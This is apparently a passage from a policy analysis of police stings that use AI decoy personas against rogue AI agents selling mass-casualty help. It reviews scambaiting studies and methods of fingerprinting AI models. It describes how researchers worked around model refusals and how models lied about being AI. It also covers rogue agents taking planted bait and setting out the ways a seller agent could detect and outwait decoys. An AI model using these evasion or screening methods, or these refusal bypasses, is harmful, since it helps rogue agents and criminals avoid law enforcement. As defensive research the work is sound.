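The personas in that deployment repeatedly asked where to send the money, a question fraudsters are eager to answer because they want to be paid. A fraudster who is wrong about the victim loses only a few minutes and an account he can replace. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in romance fraud, most of them low-level workers and survivors of trafficking. The workers had quotas to meet and sorted their targets by wealth, loneliness and gullibility, so a persona that seems rich and lonely passes that kind of screening easily.

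Like a fraudster, an AI seller wants customers to know where to send money, so the scambaiting results are fairly good evidence that personas could collect sellers' wallet addresses, which the police needed first from Anders's small orders. The results are much weaker evidence that his last request would work. A seller fooled by Anders could lose its server and all the money it can reach, so it has reason to look for signs of a decoy that a fraudster would ignore. Fraudsters may become more careful too. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models a contest in which fraudsters use AI to screen out baiters.

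Results from people who had nothing to gain by believing a persona would be more informative, and Gressel and colleagues ran one such experiment. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in romance fraud methods. The other was an AI agent, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with similar instructions and a similar invented life. Software split the agent's replies into short messages, added small typing errors and delayed the replies by a few minutes. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent of volunteers did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

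Those percentages come from 22 people, so they amount to roughly ten volunteers against four. Another ten enrolled but dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool for the AI and a puzzle game for the human, and some volunteers may just have preferred the tool. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job, without the experience or desperation of real fraudsters. The study is therefore weak evidence that an AI can do better than a trained human, but better evidence that an AI could keep up a false identity for a week with people who had no reason to suspect it. Volunteers also rated the AI higher on emotional trust and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages.

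Two details are less encouraging for a buyer persona. The volunteers liked the AI because it was warm, attentive and a good listener, qualities that models have by default and that Anders, a resentful man planning a massacre and haggling over a price, should lack. And when the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which may explain why the signs seemed so obvious afterward, but if there had been no signs, about half the volunteers would have guessed wrong. A seller that expects decoys would be looking for these signs from the first message.

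### Playing a customer

A buyer persona usually has to contact the seller first, whereas a persona posing as a fraud victim can wait to be contacted. The closest test of this is LURE, a system in which GPT-4 posed as a customer for paid sexual video chats, a trade that often serves as a front for fraud and blackmail. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched 98 groups and channels on the messaging service Telegram and found 120 accounts that seemed to be selling these chats. They wrote to all of them, usually starting by asking the price. Once a seller answered, GPT-4 took over, with instructions to keep its messages short and steer the conversation toward a payment. It could also read the price lists and payment codes that sellers sent as pictures.

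Yao and colleagues counted 53 of the 120 accounts as active sellers. Of these, 30 revealed a way to pay, eight broke off without saying why, and 15 never replied. The researchers report a success rate of 56.6% (30 of 53). The rate would be 79% among the 38 sellers known to have replied and 25% among all the accounts contacted. The researchers also treat the 30 as sellers who did not notice that they were talking to a bot, but they infer this from the fact that the sellers kept talking. A seller who suspects a bot may still send it a payment code, because the payment would be worth the same.

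One of the sellers may have been partly automated. An account that Telegram labeled as a bot greeted the persona, listed the ways to pay and explained how to order. Its replies then became more natural, and the researchers could not tell whether a person had taken over or the seller was also using a language model. The persona still got through its order smoothly, because the seller required nothing from it except payment. This single ambiguous case proves little, but it is the closest case on record to an AI buyer doing business with an AI seller.

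Anansi is another system that writes first. It contacts people who run job scams, in which the victim has to deposit money to collect supposed earnings. In *Anansi*, Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026) report that it tried 7,028 of their numbers in ten months and that 1,901 replied. Many of the rest were landlines, switched off or otherwise unreachable. Anansi pretends to be answering a message that the fraudster had sent to somebody else. The fraudsters never seemed to notice, apparently because they send too many messages to keep a record of who received them. An AI seller could easily keep such a record, so a buyer persona should not claim a previous contact that never happened.

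DarkBot works in a setting closer to a rogue seller's, asking questions on underground forums to learn about new attack methods. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) describes its eleven AI agents. Some choose the discussion, some write the question, and others check its style and safety. Across 104 live conversations, no moderator suspended a DarkBot account and nobody openly accused one of being a machine, although moderators were suspending other, cruder bots at the time. The researchers also posted 20 pairs of identical opening messages on two forums and let DarkBot join one discussion in each pair. The discussions it joined gathered 3.85 more useful items on average (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 7.38).

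General-purpose models write too politely for criminal forums, so Bossi and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite DarkBot's questions in forum slang. In a survey of 118 people with a computing background, 61% of judgments favored the messages with slang and 18% favored those without. Another component, which analyzed the mood of a discussion so that DarkBot could match it, seems to have made the messages slightly worse. The judges were not forum regulars, so the survey is weak evidence of what a suspicious regular would notice. The absence of accusations on the forums is better evidence, though an experienced criminal who spots a bot may ignore it.

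| Study | Who wrote first | Approaches | Answered | What the personas obtained | Check on messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spokoyny and colleagues | Fraudsters | 4,725 accounts made contact | Researchers engaged 568 | A lead in about 17% of conversations | A person approved the first ten exchanges, then checked at intervals |
| Siadati and colleagues | Personas | 2,638 | 1,285 | Account details in 466 conversations | A person saw every message |
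| Yao and colleagues | Personas | 120 | At least 38 | A way to pay from 30 sellers | A person saw every message |
| Pitumpe and Rahmati | Personas | 7,028 | 1,901 | 354 wallet addresses | People watched and stepped in when a reply looked artificial |
| Bossi and colleagues | Personas, in public discussions | 104 | 38 of the 90 on the two main forums | Details of attacks and stolen data | Automatic filters |

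The reply rates range from about a quarter to about a half, and the true rates among live accounts are higher. An AI seller would probably reply more often than any of these people did, because replying takes it almost no effort. For the same reason, its replies would be weaker evidence that the persona is convincing. A human fraudster who spends an evening on a persona gives up an evening with a real victim, which suggests that he believes the persona is real. A seller that can hold a thousand conversations at once might keep replying to a customer it has already given up on.

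None of the five systems does the hardest part of Anders's job, which is to pay, return as a satisfied customer and then reveal a purpose that would alarm most people. LURE ended a conversation as soon as it had a payment method, usually within a few exchanges, and its researchers bought nothing. None of the personas had to say anything alarming, and DarkBot's rules require it to leave any discussion that turns to violence. The evidence therefore covers roughly the first evening of Anders's two weeks with the agent.

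Payment is the easier of the remaining steps to build. Ordinary software could hold the wallet, cap each payment and require a person's approval for anything larger than a routine order, leaving the model only to haggle. Its tendency to agree with people could lead it to overpay, so it needs a firm price limit and the option to walk away.

Questions about the plan are harder. A seller might ask where and when the attack will take place, who else knows about it or what the client has already arranged, either to do the work properly or to test the buyer. The persona must invent answers and remain consistent with them two weeks later. In the romance experiment, the AI forgot one volunteer's name and reintroduced itself to someone it already knew. The volunteers accepted its excuse of a bad memory, but few sellers would if a client forgot which city he planned to attack. The remedy is to write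 an outline of the plan, with no technical content, into the fixed biography before the first message, then add each new detail the model invents. Anansi already keeps a permanent profile for every conversation, which the persona retains across platforms and fraudsters.

A persona can also avoid some questions by having a good reason not to know the answers. A broker like the one in the Ebisawa sting already has such a reason, and Anders could say he is hiring the agent because he does not understand the science. Ignorance makes a persona safer and may even make it more convincing, since volunteers in the romance experiment most often doubted the AI because of how much it knew.

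### When the model refuses, and what it must never say

In early trials of CHATTERBOX, the models often refused to play a victim. Models from OpenAI and a version of Meta's Llama declined to reveal personal details, even invented ones, or to go along with a fraudster's requests. Their answers were so long and stiff that some fraudsters asked whether they were talking to an AI. Other models wrote a good reply but added a comment on whether it was appropriate, which would have exposed the deception if sent. Spokoyny and colleagues dealt with these problems by forcing each reply into a fixed format and switching to newer models, DeepSeek-V3 and then Kimi K2, that followed instructions better. The LURE team replaced sensitive words with milder ones before the model saw them. If the model still refused, they reworded the instructions and tried up to three times.

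It has not been hard to get models to lie about being human. Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the role from their experiment and asked a total of 300 times, in five different wordings, whether they were an AI. None admitted it. Getting models to commit ordinary fraud is not hard either. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) put models on both sides of simulated marketplace chats and found that a plain description of an advance-fee scam was enough to get a model to run it.

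Anders's role is different because it involves the subject on which AI companies are most cautious. His messages ask for help with mass murder but don't offer any, and a safety filter may not make that distinction. Bossi and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, marks most talk of hacking as unsafe, which made it useless for a system that has to discuss hacking. A filter for mass-casualty weapons would probably be even stricter. It might let Anders order his first summaries, then cut him off partway through the only conversation that matters to the operation.

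A police force could ask an AI company to relax its safeguards for authorized work, but the company could later withdraw permission, and every conversation would pass through its servers. The police could instead use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. DarkBot used open-weight models, partly to avoid sharing personal information with AI companies. For the agents that had to reason about attacks, it used a version of Google's Gemma 3 that had been modified so that it no longer tended to refuse. CHATTERBOX also used open-weight models, but rented them from a hosting service. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed ones, so a police force would lose little quality by using one.

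A model that never refuses to play Anders would remove a layer of protection, though, because it will also not refuse to explain things that Anders should not know. This danger is easy to miss because the buyer is supposed to be the one asking for information, but a capable seller will ask questions back. It may propose a method and ask whether that suits the client's equipment, or make a mistake that a knowledgeable model would be inclined to correct. It might also pose as a confused contractor to find out what the client knows. If the persona answers helpfully, the police have given a rogue agent dangerous knowledge that it can sell to the next client.

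So the persona should really be ignorant, as far as the designers can manage it. The biography should contain nothing technical, and the rules should make Anders respond to technical questions by changing the subject, losing his temper or saying that he is paying somebody else to worry about that. A separate model that has kept its safety training should read each outgoing message and block any that would teach the seller something technical. Because this second model doesn't have to stay in character, using two models is easier than finding one that is good at both playing a murderer and withholding information.

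DarkBot reports tests of such a filter. Bossi and colleagues gave its last filter 347 harmful questions from a public test set, and it stopped 89.6% of them. After the slang model had rewritten the same questions, as it does with every message DarkBot posts, the filter stopped 85.6%. Most of the questions that got through were borderline, such as how to tattoo oneself. The researchers also tested a component that looks for *jailbreaks*, messages designed to make a model break its rules, and it missed 7.2% of 845 attempts. Multiplying the two failure rates gives a jailbreak about a 1% chance of getting past both, assuming that they fail independently. A seller that deliberately looked for wording to confuse both would make them fail together more often.

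Even a good filter can let something through at scale. If a thousand decoys each send 30 messages, and one message in a thousand contains something dangerous, a filter that misses 14% of the 30 dangerous messages would pass about four. Having a person read every message would help, but in the five-month email deployment that meant about 60 messages a day, while a thousand decoys running over two weeks would produce more than 2,000 a day. As a compromise, the model could handle small talk and prices alone, and someone with the right training could read any reply to a technical question before it is sent. The delay would do little harm, since real clients also take hours to answer. If no safe answer exists, Anders can stop writing, as real customers often do.

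An AI seller can also send the police dangerous material. The police need only the agent's acceptance and wallet address, not the work itself. A human seller would normally accept first and deliver days later, which leaves time to end the conversation. An AI seller might finish the research within minutes and attach it to its acceptance message, so the software should quarantine incoming files before the persona's model or an unprepared officer reads them.

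## How a seller could tell a decoy from a real client

Once Anders has described his plan, the agent has to judge whether he means it. *Screening* is anything a seller does to separate real clients from decoys before it commits itself. It finds signs that are more or less common among real clients than among decoys, but these seldom give a certain answer. The value of each sign depends on how many decoys there are.

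Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much. In terms of odds it reads:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × (share of real clients who show it ÷ share of decoys who show it)

The fraction in parentheses is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose nine decoys approach a seller for every real mass-casualty client. The decoy share, q, is then 0.9, and the odds that any one client is real are 1 to 9. If a client does something that 80% of real clients would do but only 8% of decoys would, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the odds become 10 to 9. Out of 100 clients, about 8 real ones and 7 decoys would show this sign. A seller that works only for clients who show it would turn away about 83 decoys, but almost half of its remaining clients would still be decoys.

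A second sign of the same strength would raise the odds to 100 to 9, or about a 92% chance that the buyer is a real client. This assumes decoys that show the first sign are no more likely than other decoys to show the second. But an operation with the money and skill to pass one test would probably pass the next, so in practice a second sign adds less.

The seller also has to guess the numbers that go into the formula. Without past mass-casualty clients to go by, it can't know what share of them would pay in advance or lose their temper when questioned. It can read court records and news reports, but so can the people who write the personas. Personas can have flaws as long as they show each sign about as often as real clients do, because the ratio is then about 1 and the sign doesn't help the seller tell them apart. If a fifth of real clients would contradict themselves about their plans,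 a fifth of the decoys can too.

### What the conversation gives away

The easiest way for an AI seller to screen clients is to talk to them. The seller can look for contradictions, ask about motives, and notice what the client seems to want. A decoy may press for explicit agreement to do the job and then lose interest in delivery, which a real client would care about. The persona's designers can correct this by giving it a real client's worries about price, quality and deadlines.

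The seller can also check whether an AI is writing the messages. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) cites detectors that separate AI text from human text with over 99% accuracy. Short, misspelled messages about money would probably give a detector less evidence. But suppose the seller has a perfect detector and learns that an AI writes for Anders.

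Discovering that a buyer writes through an AI is stronger evidence of a decoy if few real clients do the same. Suppose the odds that the buyer is real start at 1 to 9, and 95% of decoys write through an AI. If only 5% of real clients do, the discovery lowers the odds to 1 to 171, and the seller can safely walk away. If half of real clients do, the odds fall only to about 1 to 17, and if 95% do, they stay at 1 to 9. Real clients have good reasons to use an AI, which can disguise their writing style, translate for them, and shop around for sellers while they sleep. On iLands, agents already hire one another. Nobody knows what share of mass-casualty clients would work this way, but as agents become ordinary customers, the use of an AI becomes weaker evidence that a buyer is a decoy.

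Proof that the client is human is no safer. It would exclude Anders, but not an undercover officer who types his own messages.

### Which model is behind the client

A more precise test identifies the AI model itself. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a tool that does this by sending a chatbot only eight questions. Some ask the model about itself, some touch on subjects that models are trained to treat carefully, and some are garbled. A small neural network then compares the answers with those of known models. It identified the correct one of 42 versions 95% of the time, even when the chatbots had instructions that were not in the network's training data. For models that were in its database but not in its training data, the rate was 81%.

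Anders can refuse to answer odd questions, as an irritable customer might, but ordinary ones may still reveal which model is behind him. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced their special questions with 30 everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence, they still identified the model with about 90% accuracy. A defense that altered the answers to the two most revealing kinds of question cut accuracy by more than half, but they recovered most of it by switching to other kinds. They think nobody can fully hide a model's habits while keeping it useful, because those habits are so bound up with how it works.

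White and colleagues had an AI "detective" hold ordinary conversations, with no special questions, with agents running on six different models. The subjects included customer support and negotiation. After a few turns, a program that counted words, letter sequences and punctuation habits identified the right model 98% of the time. A seller could do the same while haggling over a price.

These results come from models the tools were already set up to recognize. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap for a harder task, tracing a suspect model to the one it descends from, and the tool ranked the right parent first in only 5 of 22 cases. So a persona running on a modified open-weight model would be harder to identify. But the methods are improving. *AdaptPrint* (2026) reports that its tool, which builds each question from the model's last answer, consistently beats earlier ones.

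Asking the client which model it is works badly. Pasquini and colleagues list 14 models that named the wrong model or maker, often because they had learned from another company's output. In October 2026, volunteers called Swarmchasers discovered agents on Tencent's servers, several of which said they were Anthropic's Claude. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that the volunteers compared the agents' writing with Claude's and thought the claim unlikely. Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026) reports that when they asked Hy3, one of Tencent's own models, which model it was, it said Claude in 29 of 36 attempts. Tencent says its own models were not behind the agents, so that test shows only that such answers are unreliable.

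Knowing which model writes for Anders would help the seller only if police and real clients tend to choose different models, and they may well not. A real client who wants an AI to write about mass murder meets the same refusals as the police do, and would probably end up with one of the same few open-weight models. The model is therefore a weak sign for judging a single client, but it matters much more when a seller compares many clients.

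The police can use the same method on the seller. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) studies how to identify the model and software behind an automated attack using only what the attack does to a system, without any conversation. A few weeks of messages about prices may be enough to identify a seller's model.

### Accounts and money

A forum account has a creation date, a record of posts, and people who have dealt with it. Cryptocurrency often has a public history too, showing which wallets a payment passed through. Both histories are hard to fake at short notice, so they look like better evidence than anything Anders writes.

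A thin account history would not reliably identify a decoy, because many real clients would have one too. Few would plan more than one massacre, and a careful client would open a new account for it. A seller that rejected every new account would therefore lose much of its market. Working accounts do not show that a buyer is a person either. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an email from a self-described AI agent that had a server, a wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to raise that to $10. The agent wrote that identity checks had blocked it "zero times in twenty hours." The email is the only evidence for this, and the agent's rules forbade it to defeat such checks, so it may have used only services without them. Still, if an agent with five dollars can set up its own mail server and wallet, so can a decoy or a real client's assistant.

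A long account history is better evidence that a client is real, but defenders who can't borrow a real customer's account can open accounts now and let personas post from them for a year, which is inexpensive but slow. The source of the money is harder to disguise, because police funds have to enter the payment system somewhere. The seller only has to notice that several clients who claim never to have met are paying from the same source, even if it can't prove that the source is a police force.

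### Proof that costs something

Human criminals face the same problem. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the standard study of how they deal with it, the sociologist Diego Gambetta argues that because anyone can claim to be a criminal, they look for *costly signals*, meaning evidence that a genuine partner can provide but an impostor can't or won't. A prison record is one, since few officers would serve years in prison to get it. Committing a serious crime on request is another, because an undercover officer would normally have to refuse.

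A deposit is the easiest costly signal to ask for online. Chetrus, the uranium smuggler in Moldova, relied on the belief that intelligence services never part with their money. If he were roughly right, and 60% of real clients but only 20% of decoys would pay $5,000 in advance, a payment would raise the odds that a client is real from 1:9 to 1:3. But a deposit costs the police no more than anyone else, so it works as a test only while they are reluctant to pay. If a police force decided to fund every decoy, its decoys might pay 95% of the time. Prompt payment would then suggest a decoy, because a real client with a grievance and limited savings would hesitate more often.

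Whether it makes sense for a seller to ask for references depends on the market. A seller of stolen passwords can ask a new customer who sent him. This makes less sense for mass-casualty work, because a lone attacker has nobody to vouch for him and puts himself in danger by telling more people about his plan. The seller could insist on references anyway, but he would turn away most real clients along with the decoys.

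Committing a crime at the seller's request is the strongest of these proofs that a buyer is real. Suppose that one buyer in ten is a real client, that 20% of real clients would commit the crime, and that 1% of decoys could appear to. The odds that a buyer who passes is real are then about 2 to 1, up from 1 to 9. A refusal hardly changes the odds, because 80% of real clients refuse too. Someone planning an attack has good reason to refuse, since they don't want to be arrested first for something smaller. The test therefore gives the seller a few clients it can trust fairly well, but it loses four out of five real ones.

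An AI seller would also struggle to check such a proof. Gambetta's criminals often know one another's neighborhoods, families and prison records, but the agent in this story has only a chat window. AI can fabricate photographs and documents, and even if a crime certainly happened, someone else may have committed it. Gambetta also describes criminals who exchange compromising information so that neither can safely betray the other. But Anders can confess to anything, because he has no real identity to expose. To make a confession risky, the seller would have to establish who the client is, and a real client would be more likely than a decoy to object to that.

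No kind of evidence is both easy for the seller to get and hard for a decoy to provide. Talking to a buyer takes little effort, but it becomes a less reliable test as more real clients use AI. Asking the buyer to commit a crime is the most reliable test, but it drives away real customers. How strictly a seller screens buyers affects how many decoys are needed.

### Why a thousand decoys may count as one

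The odds calculation treats each client as independent of the others. AI personas are not independent if they share a model, a set of instructions or a wallet, because a seller that exposes one persona can then look for the same trait in the rest.

Suppose a thousand decoys each have a 5% chance of being recognized. If their flaws are unrelated, the seller will recognize about 50 and miss the other 950. If they all share one flaw, there is a 95% chance that it recognizes none of them and a 5% chance that it recognizes them all. An average of 950 decoys go unrecognized in both cases, but the shared flaw creates a real risk of losing every decoy at once. That would hurt the defenders by more than the number of lost decoys suggests. If 900 of a seller's 1,000 clients are decoys and it learns to recognize all of them, it can work for the other 100 with more confidence than before.

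People have already found AI agents in this way. In September 2026, hours after the first report on the agents that had been using a German wiki, the researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned. He had given the report's data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases those agents used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The October fleet's agents left their results in separate online inboxes, but the volunteers traced all 17 that they inspected to Tencent's servers in Hong Kong, as TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports. A seller could search for decoys by the same means, although a sting's designers would design them to look unrelated, which nobody had done with these agents.

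Shared instructions are harder to spot than shared servers. White and colleagues trained a program to judge whether two conversations it had never seen came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same instructions. They measured its performance by *AUC*, the chance that it gives a higher score to a matching pair than to a non-matching one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with 50 from each. It remained useful when another model paraphrased every reply, which is much like DarkBot's slang rewriting.

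A thousand strangers form about half a million pairs, so a test that scores 0.77 would produce too many false matches for a seller to sort them. The higher score depends on the seller already knowing which 50 conversations belong together. Personas with different biographies also have partly different instructions, which should make them harder to link than the agents in the main experiment. But White and colleagues tried the program on real conversations that CHATTERBOX had held with suspected fraudsters, after removing repeated scripts and changing the names. The program scored 0.87 at telling whether two conversations were with the same fraudster. If it can link fraudsters from their chats with an invented victim, it can probably link some buyers from their chats with a seller.

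The obvious remedy is to divide the decoys into groups that share nothing with one another. With 50 groups of 20, one mistake exposes 20 decoys instead of all 1,000. Separate wallets, accounts and instructions mostly just take work to set up. Separate models are harder to find, because only a few are capable enough and don't refuse to play a murderer, though training each group's model on different writing would help. A seller also needs to meet many decoys to compare them, so one that hears from two in a year can learn little unless it pools transcripts with its copies or with other sellers.

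An exposed decoy can still help deter a seller, because it proves that stings are going on and gives the seller a reason to distrust every other client who makes the same request. That benefit disappears if all the decoys share the flaw that exposed this one, because the seller then knows how to recognize the rest.

### Do AI agents take bait?

A seller may use none of these tests, even if all of them are available. The best evidence of how agents behave when strangers offer them something comes from the October fleet. The volunteers published a preliminary report on October 4, while the agents were still trying to extract information from Amap, a Chinese map service. According to *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), a message in one of the agents' inboxes later suggested that agents had read the report, so the volunteers added text to it that human readers could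 not see. The text described a service that would fetch data from the web for agents, with the help of another agent that could operate a computer. Dagens PS calls the text a tip about a free AI service, but the volunteers ran the service themselves, together with a Claude agent.

According to TechRadar, the text also falsely claimed that the service had already helped other agents. Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026), a translation of a New York Times article, reports that the mailbox held about ten messages by the following day. The agents had responded to bait on the same page where the volunteers described hunting them.

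In one exchange, an agent wanted to confirm how many entrance labels a map showed for a tourist site. When volunteers it didn't know sent an answer, the agent compared it with data it had obtained separately, found six labels in both, and thanked them. It apparently checked the answer much more carefully than it checked the volunteers themselves. When asked for details of the computer it was running on, it named the type of closed environment but withheld the rest for security reasons.

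These agents were taking part in an evaluation, not selling anything, and Tencent said it had not intended their browsing, according to a Reuters story published by Boursorama as *Tencent affirme que ses agents IA ont adopté un comportement de navigation*. They had questions to answer, the offer was free, and they would not have lost anything they were trying to keep if they had guessed wrong about the mailbox. It is also unclear how many agents read the hidden text and ignored it, so ten messages could mean that most of them responded or that hardly any did.

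The episode is fairly good evidence about the early part of a sting. An agent may accept something it needs for its task from a stranger if it passes inspection, and a seller can check a $60 payment without asking who Anders is. The episode is poor evidence about the last part, when Anders asks for something dangerous and the seller could lose its server and savings.

### When the seller thinks the request is unreal

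Recent AI models often suspect that they are being tested, and a stranger who wants help killing a city's inhabitants is more likely than most customers to raise that suspicion. A suspicious seller may still accept the request because it believes that nobody can get hurt, which makes its acceptance hard to interpret.

Suppose police send Anders to 100 sellers, 20 of which would take the job from a real client. If every seller believes in him, only those 20 accept, and each acceptance identifies a dangerous seller. If half of the other 80 decide that he is a test or a fantasist and accept, the police count 60 acceptances, only a third of them from sellers that would help a real killer. If, in addition, half of the 20 willing sellers suspect a trap and refuse, acceptances fall to 50, only 10 of them from willing sellers, and the 50 refusals include 10 from dangerous sellers.

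Taking the $5,000 deposit doesn't prove that the seller intends to do the work. A seller that thinks Anders is a fool can keep the money and deliver nothing, as many human fraudsters would. Starting the work is better evidence, especially if the seller spends its own money on it, but the police can't let dangerous research continue just to find out whether the seller is sincere.

This uncertainty matters less when deciding whether to shut a seller down than when estimating how many sellers are dangerous. The agent's break-ins are reason enough to cut off its server, whatever it believed about Anders. But a claim that 60% of sellers would help with mass murder depends entirely on what those sellers believed about their buyers.

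Such a claim would be more reliable if the hosting company preserved the agent's files before closing the account, since they may include its notes on Anders. Without those files, the police see only the messages the agent sent, whereas researchers in a laboratory can often read what a model writes while it reasons. The police could also make the claim more reliable by randomly assigning personas of differing quality to sellers. If the more believable personas receive fewer acceptances, some of the sellers that accepted the less believable ones probably suspected a decoy and pretended to be fooled.

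## How many decoys it takes to change a seller's decision

An AI seller that can't tell Anders from a real mass-casualty client can still decide on averages, as an insurer does. Suppose it gains V from a real client. To a decoy it loses L, which covers the money that an exchange freezes, the price of new accounts, and the customers who can no longer find it. It also spends c on every client who asks for such work, real or not. If a fraction q of these clients are decoys, the average gain from taking one on is

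(1 − q)V − qL − c

The work pays as long as this is above zero, so the seller should stop when the decoy share reaches

q* = (V − c) ÷ (V + L)

For planning, it is easier to count decoys per real client. The same threshold is then (V − c) ÷ (L + c).

An established seller with V = $50,000, L = $5,000 and c = $500 should stop at a decoy share of 0.9, or nine decoys for every real client. The dollar amounts are guesses. The $5,000 is about four months of the fictional agent's running costs, and the $50,000 is for a client much richer than Anders claims to be. If V were the $15,000 he offers, fewer than three decoys per real client would be enough.

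The number of decoys needed depends heavily on what the seller stands to lose. If the seller is one of many copies, each with a small wallet, a shutdown might cost it only $100, and it might spend only $100 on each client. With V still at $50,000, it should keep selling until there are about 250 decoys per real client. Police who planned for the established seller but faced one of these copies would have less than a twentieth of the decoys they needed.

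### Tests and deposits

Screening raises the number further. Suppose the seller has a free test of any kind that 80% of real clients pass but only 10% of decoys. Out of 10 real clients and 720 decoys, 8 real clients and 72 decoys pass. That is nine decoys per real client, the established seller's threshold without screening. The test multiplies the threshold by 8, to 72 for the established seller and about 2,000 for the copy. It also turns away a fifth of the real clients, which lowers the seller's income but not the threshold.

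A deposit helps the seller even if it reveals nothing about the client. If every decoy pays a non-refundable deposit D, the seller's loss to a decoy shrinks to L − D, and the threshold becomes (V − c) ÷ (L + c − D). A real client's deposit is already part of V. Anders's $5,000 deposit would raise the established seller's threshold from 9 decoys per real client to 99. At $5,500, which is L + c, the seller breaks even on decoys, and no number of them will deter it. Above that, it makes money from each one. The copy would make a $4,800 profit on every decoy that paid it $5,000, enough to run an agent at $40 a day for four months.

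| Seller | V | L | c | Deposit kept from each decoy | Decoys per real client | The same, with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established, rich client | $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 | None | 9 | 72 |
| Established, Anders's price | $15,000 | $5,000 | $500 | None | 2.6 | 21 |
| Established, rich client | $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 | $5,000 | 99 | 792 |
| Easily replaced copy | $50,000 | $100 | $100 | None | About 250 | About 2,000 |
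| Easily replaced copy | $50,000 | $100 | $100 | $5,000 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Only money the seller keeps counts toward D. If an exchange freezes the deposit along with everything else in four out of five cases, the seller keeps $1,000 on average, and the established seller's threshold falls from 99 to 11. A seller that moves each payment straight to a wallet only it controls would keep all of it. A persona can haggle over the deposit or offer to pay on delivery, but defenders don't know L, and for the copy even $200 is too much.

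A seller that keeps deposits and delivers nothing does even better because it has no work to pay for. It earns D from a real client and D − L from a decoy. With a $5,000 deposit, even the established seller loses nothing by agreeing to every request, so its acceptance is even weaker evidence of willingness.

### Sellers that can rank their clients

A seller probably finds some clients more convincing than others and chooses how convincing a client must be, so a pass-or-fail test is a crude model of screening. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) shows that fraudsters make the same choice about victims. A fraudster who nets G from each viable victim and loses C on each other person can profit from pursuing everyone only if viable victims make up more than C ÷ (G + C) of the population. Substituting G = V − c and C = L + c gives the seller's threshold.

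In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the loss, as it is for the established seller, and the fraudster ranks a random viable victim above a random other person 90% of the time. Herley's curve implies that a seller with the same ability, facing nine decoys per real client, would still do best to accept about 82% of real clients and 18% of decoys. With 99 decoys per real client, it would accept 34% of real clients and 1.3% of decoys. With 900, it would accept only about 5% of real clients, but it would still make a small profit on average by working only for those who looked almost certain to be real.

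A seller that ranks buyers well never has reason to stop selling altogether, however many decoys it faces. As decoys increase, it becomes choosier and turns away a growing share of real clients. This helps defenders, but the effect is more gradual than the thresholds suggest.

Herley proposes adding false targets on purpose, and points out that a tenfold fall in the density of victims can cut the number of victims found a thousandfold. Decoys would have a smaller effect, because Herley's figures measure successful attacks as a share of the whole population, and decoys enlarge that population without removing any real clients. In one of his cases, a tenfold fall in density cuts the share by a factor of 45. If decoys alone caused that fall, the number of real victims would drop by a factor of only 4.5, because the population would be ten times larger.

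His answer to the title's question is that an absurd story drives away everyone but the most gullible before the fraudster spends any effort on them. An AI seller can't easily copy this trick because decoys, unlike the skeptical people who ignore the email, are trying to be chosen.

Sellers with little money should stop well before the threshold, because they may go broke while waiting for a real client. At eight decoys per real client, the established seller still makes a profit on average. But if it has only $11,000, two decoys would ruin it, and there is a 79% chance that its first two clients will both be decoys. Its chance of meeting a real client in time reaches 50% only when the ratio falls to about 2.4 decoys per real client. Herley gives a similar example of a fraudster with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts. He has a 60% chance of running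 out of money before his first victim. Copies that pool their savings can absorb such bad luck, so it mostly hurts sellers that work alone.

### A simulated contest between AI agents

In the calculations so far, the seller decides once, but in a real conversation it could change its decision after every message. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* models such a conversation between an automated fraudster and someone who is either a real victim or a baiting agent. The fraudster can't tell which, but it knows the true share of baiters. If that share is 30%, it starts out 70% confident that it is talking to a victim.

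Each turn produces a green, yellow or red signal. Victims give a green signal 70% of the time and a red one 5% of the time, while baiters give green 20% of the time and red 30%. The fraudster uses Bayes' rule to update its confidence that it is talking to a victim. If that confidence starts at 70%, one green signal raises it to 89% and one red signal lowers it to 28%. The fraudster first builds trust, then tells the false story, asks for money and finally discloses where to send it. It moves through these stages faster when it is more confident. At 70% confidence, it has about an 82% chance of leaving the trust-building stage on a given turn, compared with about 35% at 28% confidence. It can also walk away at any stage.

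The payoffs are in arbitrary points. The fraudster gains 100 when a victim pays, loses 5 for each turn spent on a baiter, and loses 20 for walking away. The baiter gains 3 for each turn it keeps the fraudster busy and 150 for obtaining account details. For each setting, the researchers had a program adjust both sides' strategies until neither could improve, then simulated 2,000 conversations.

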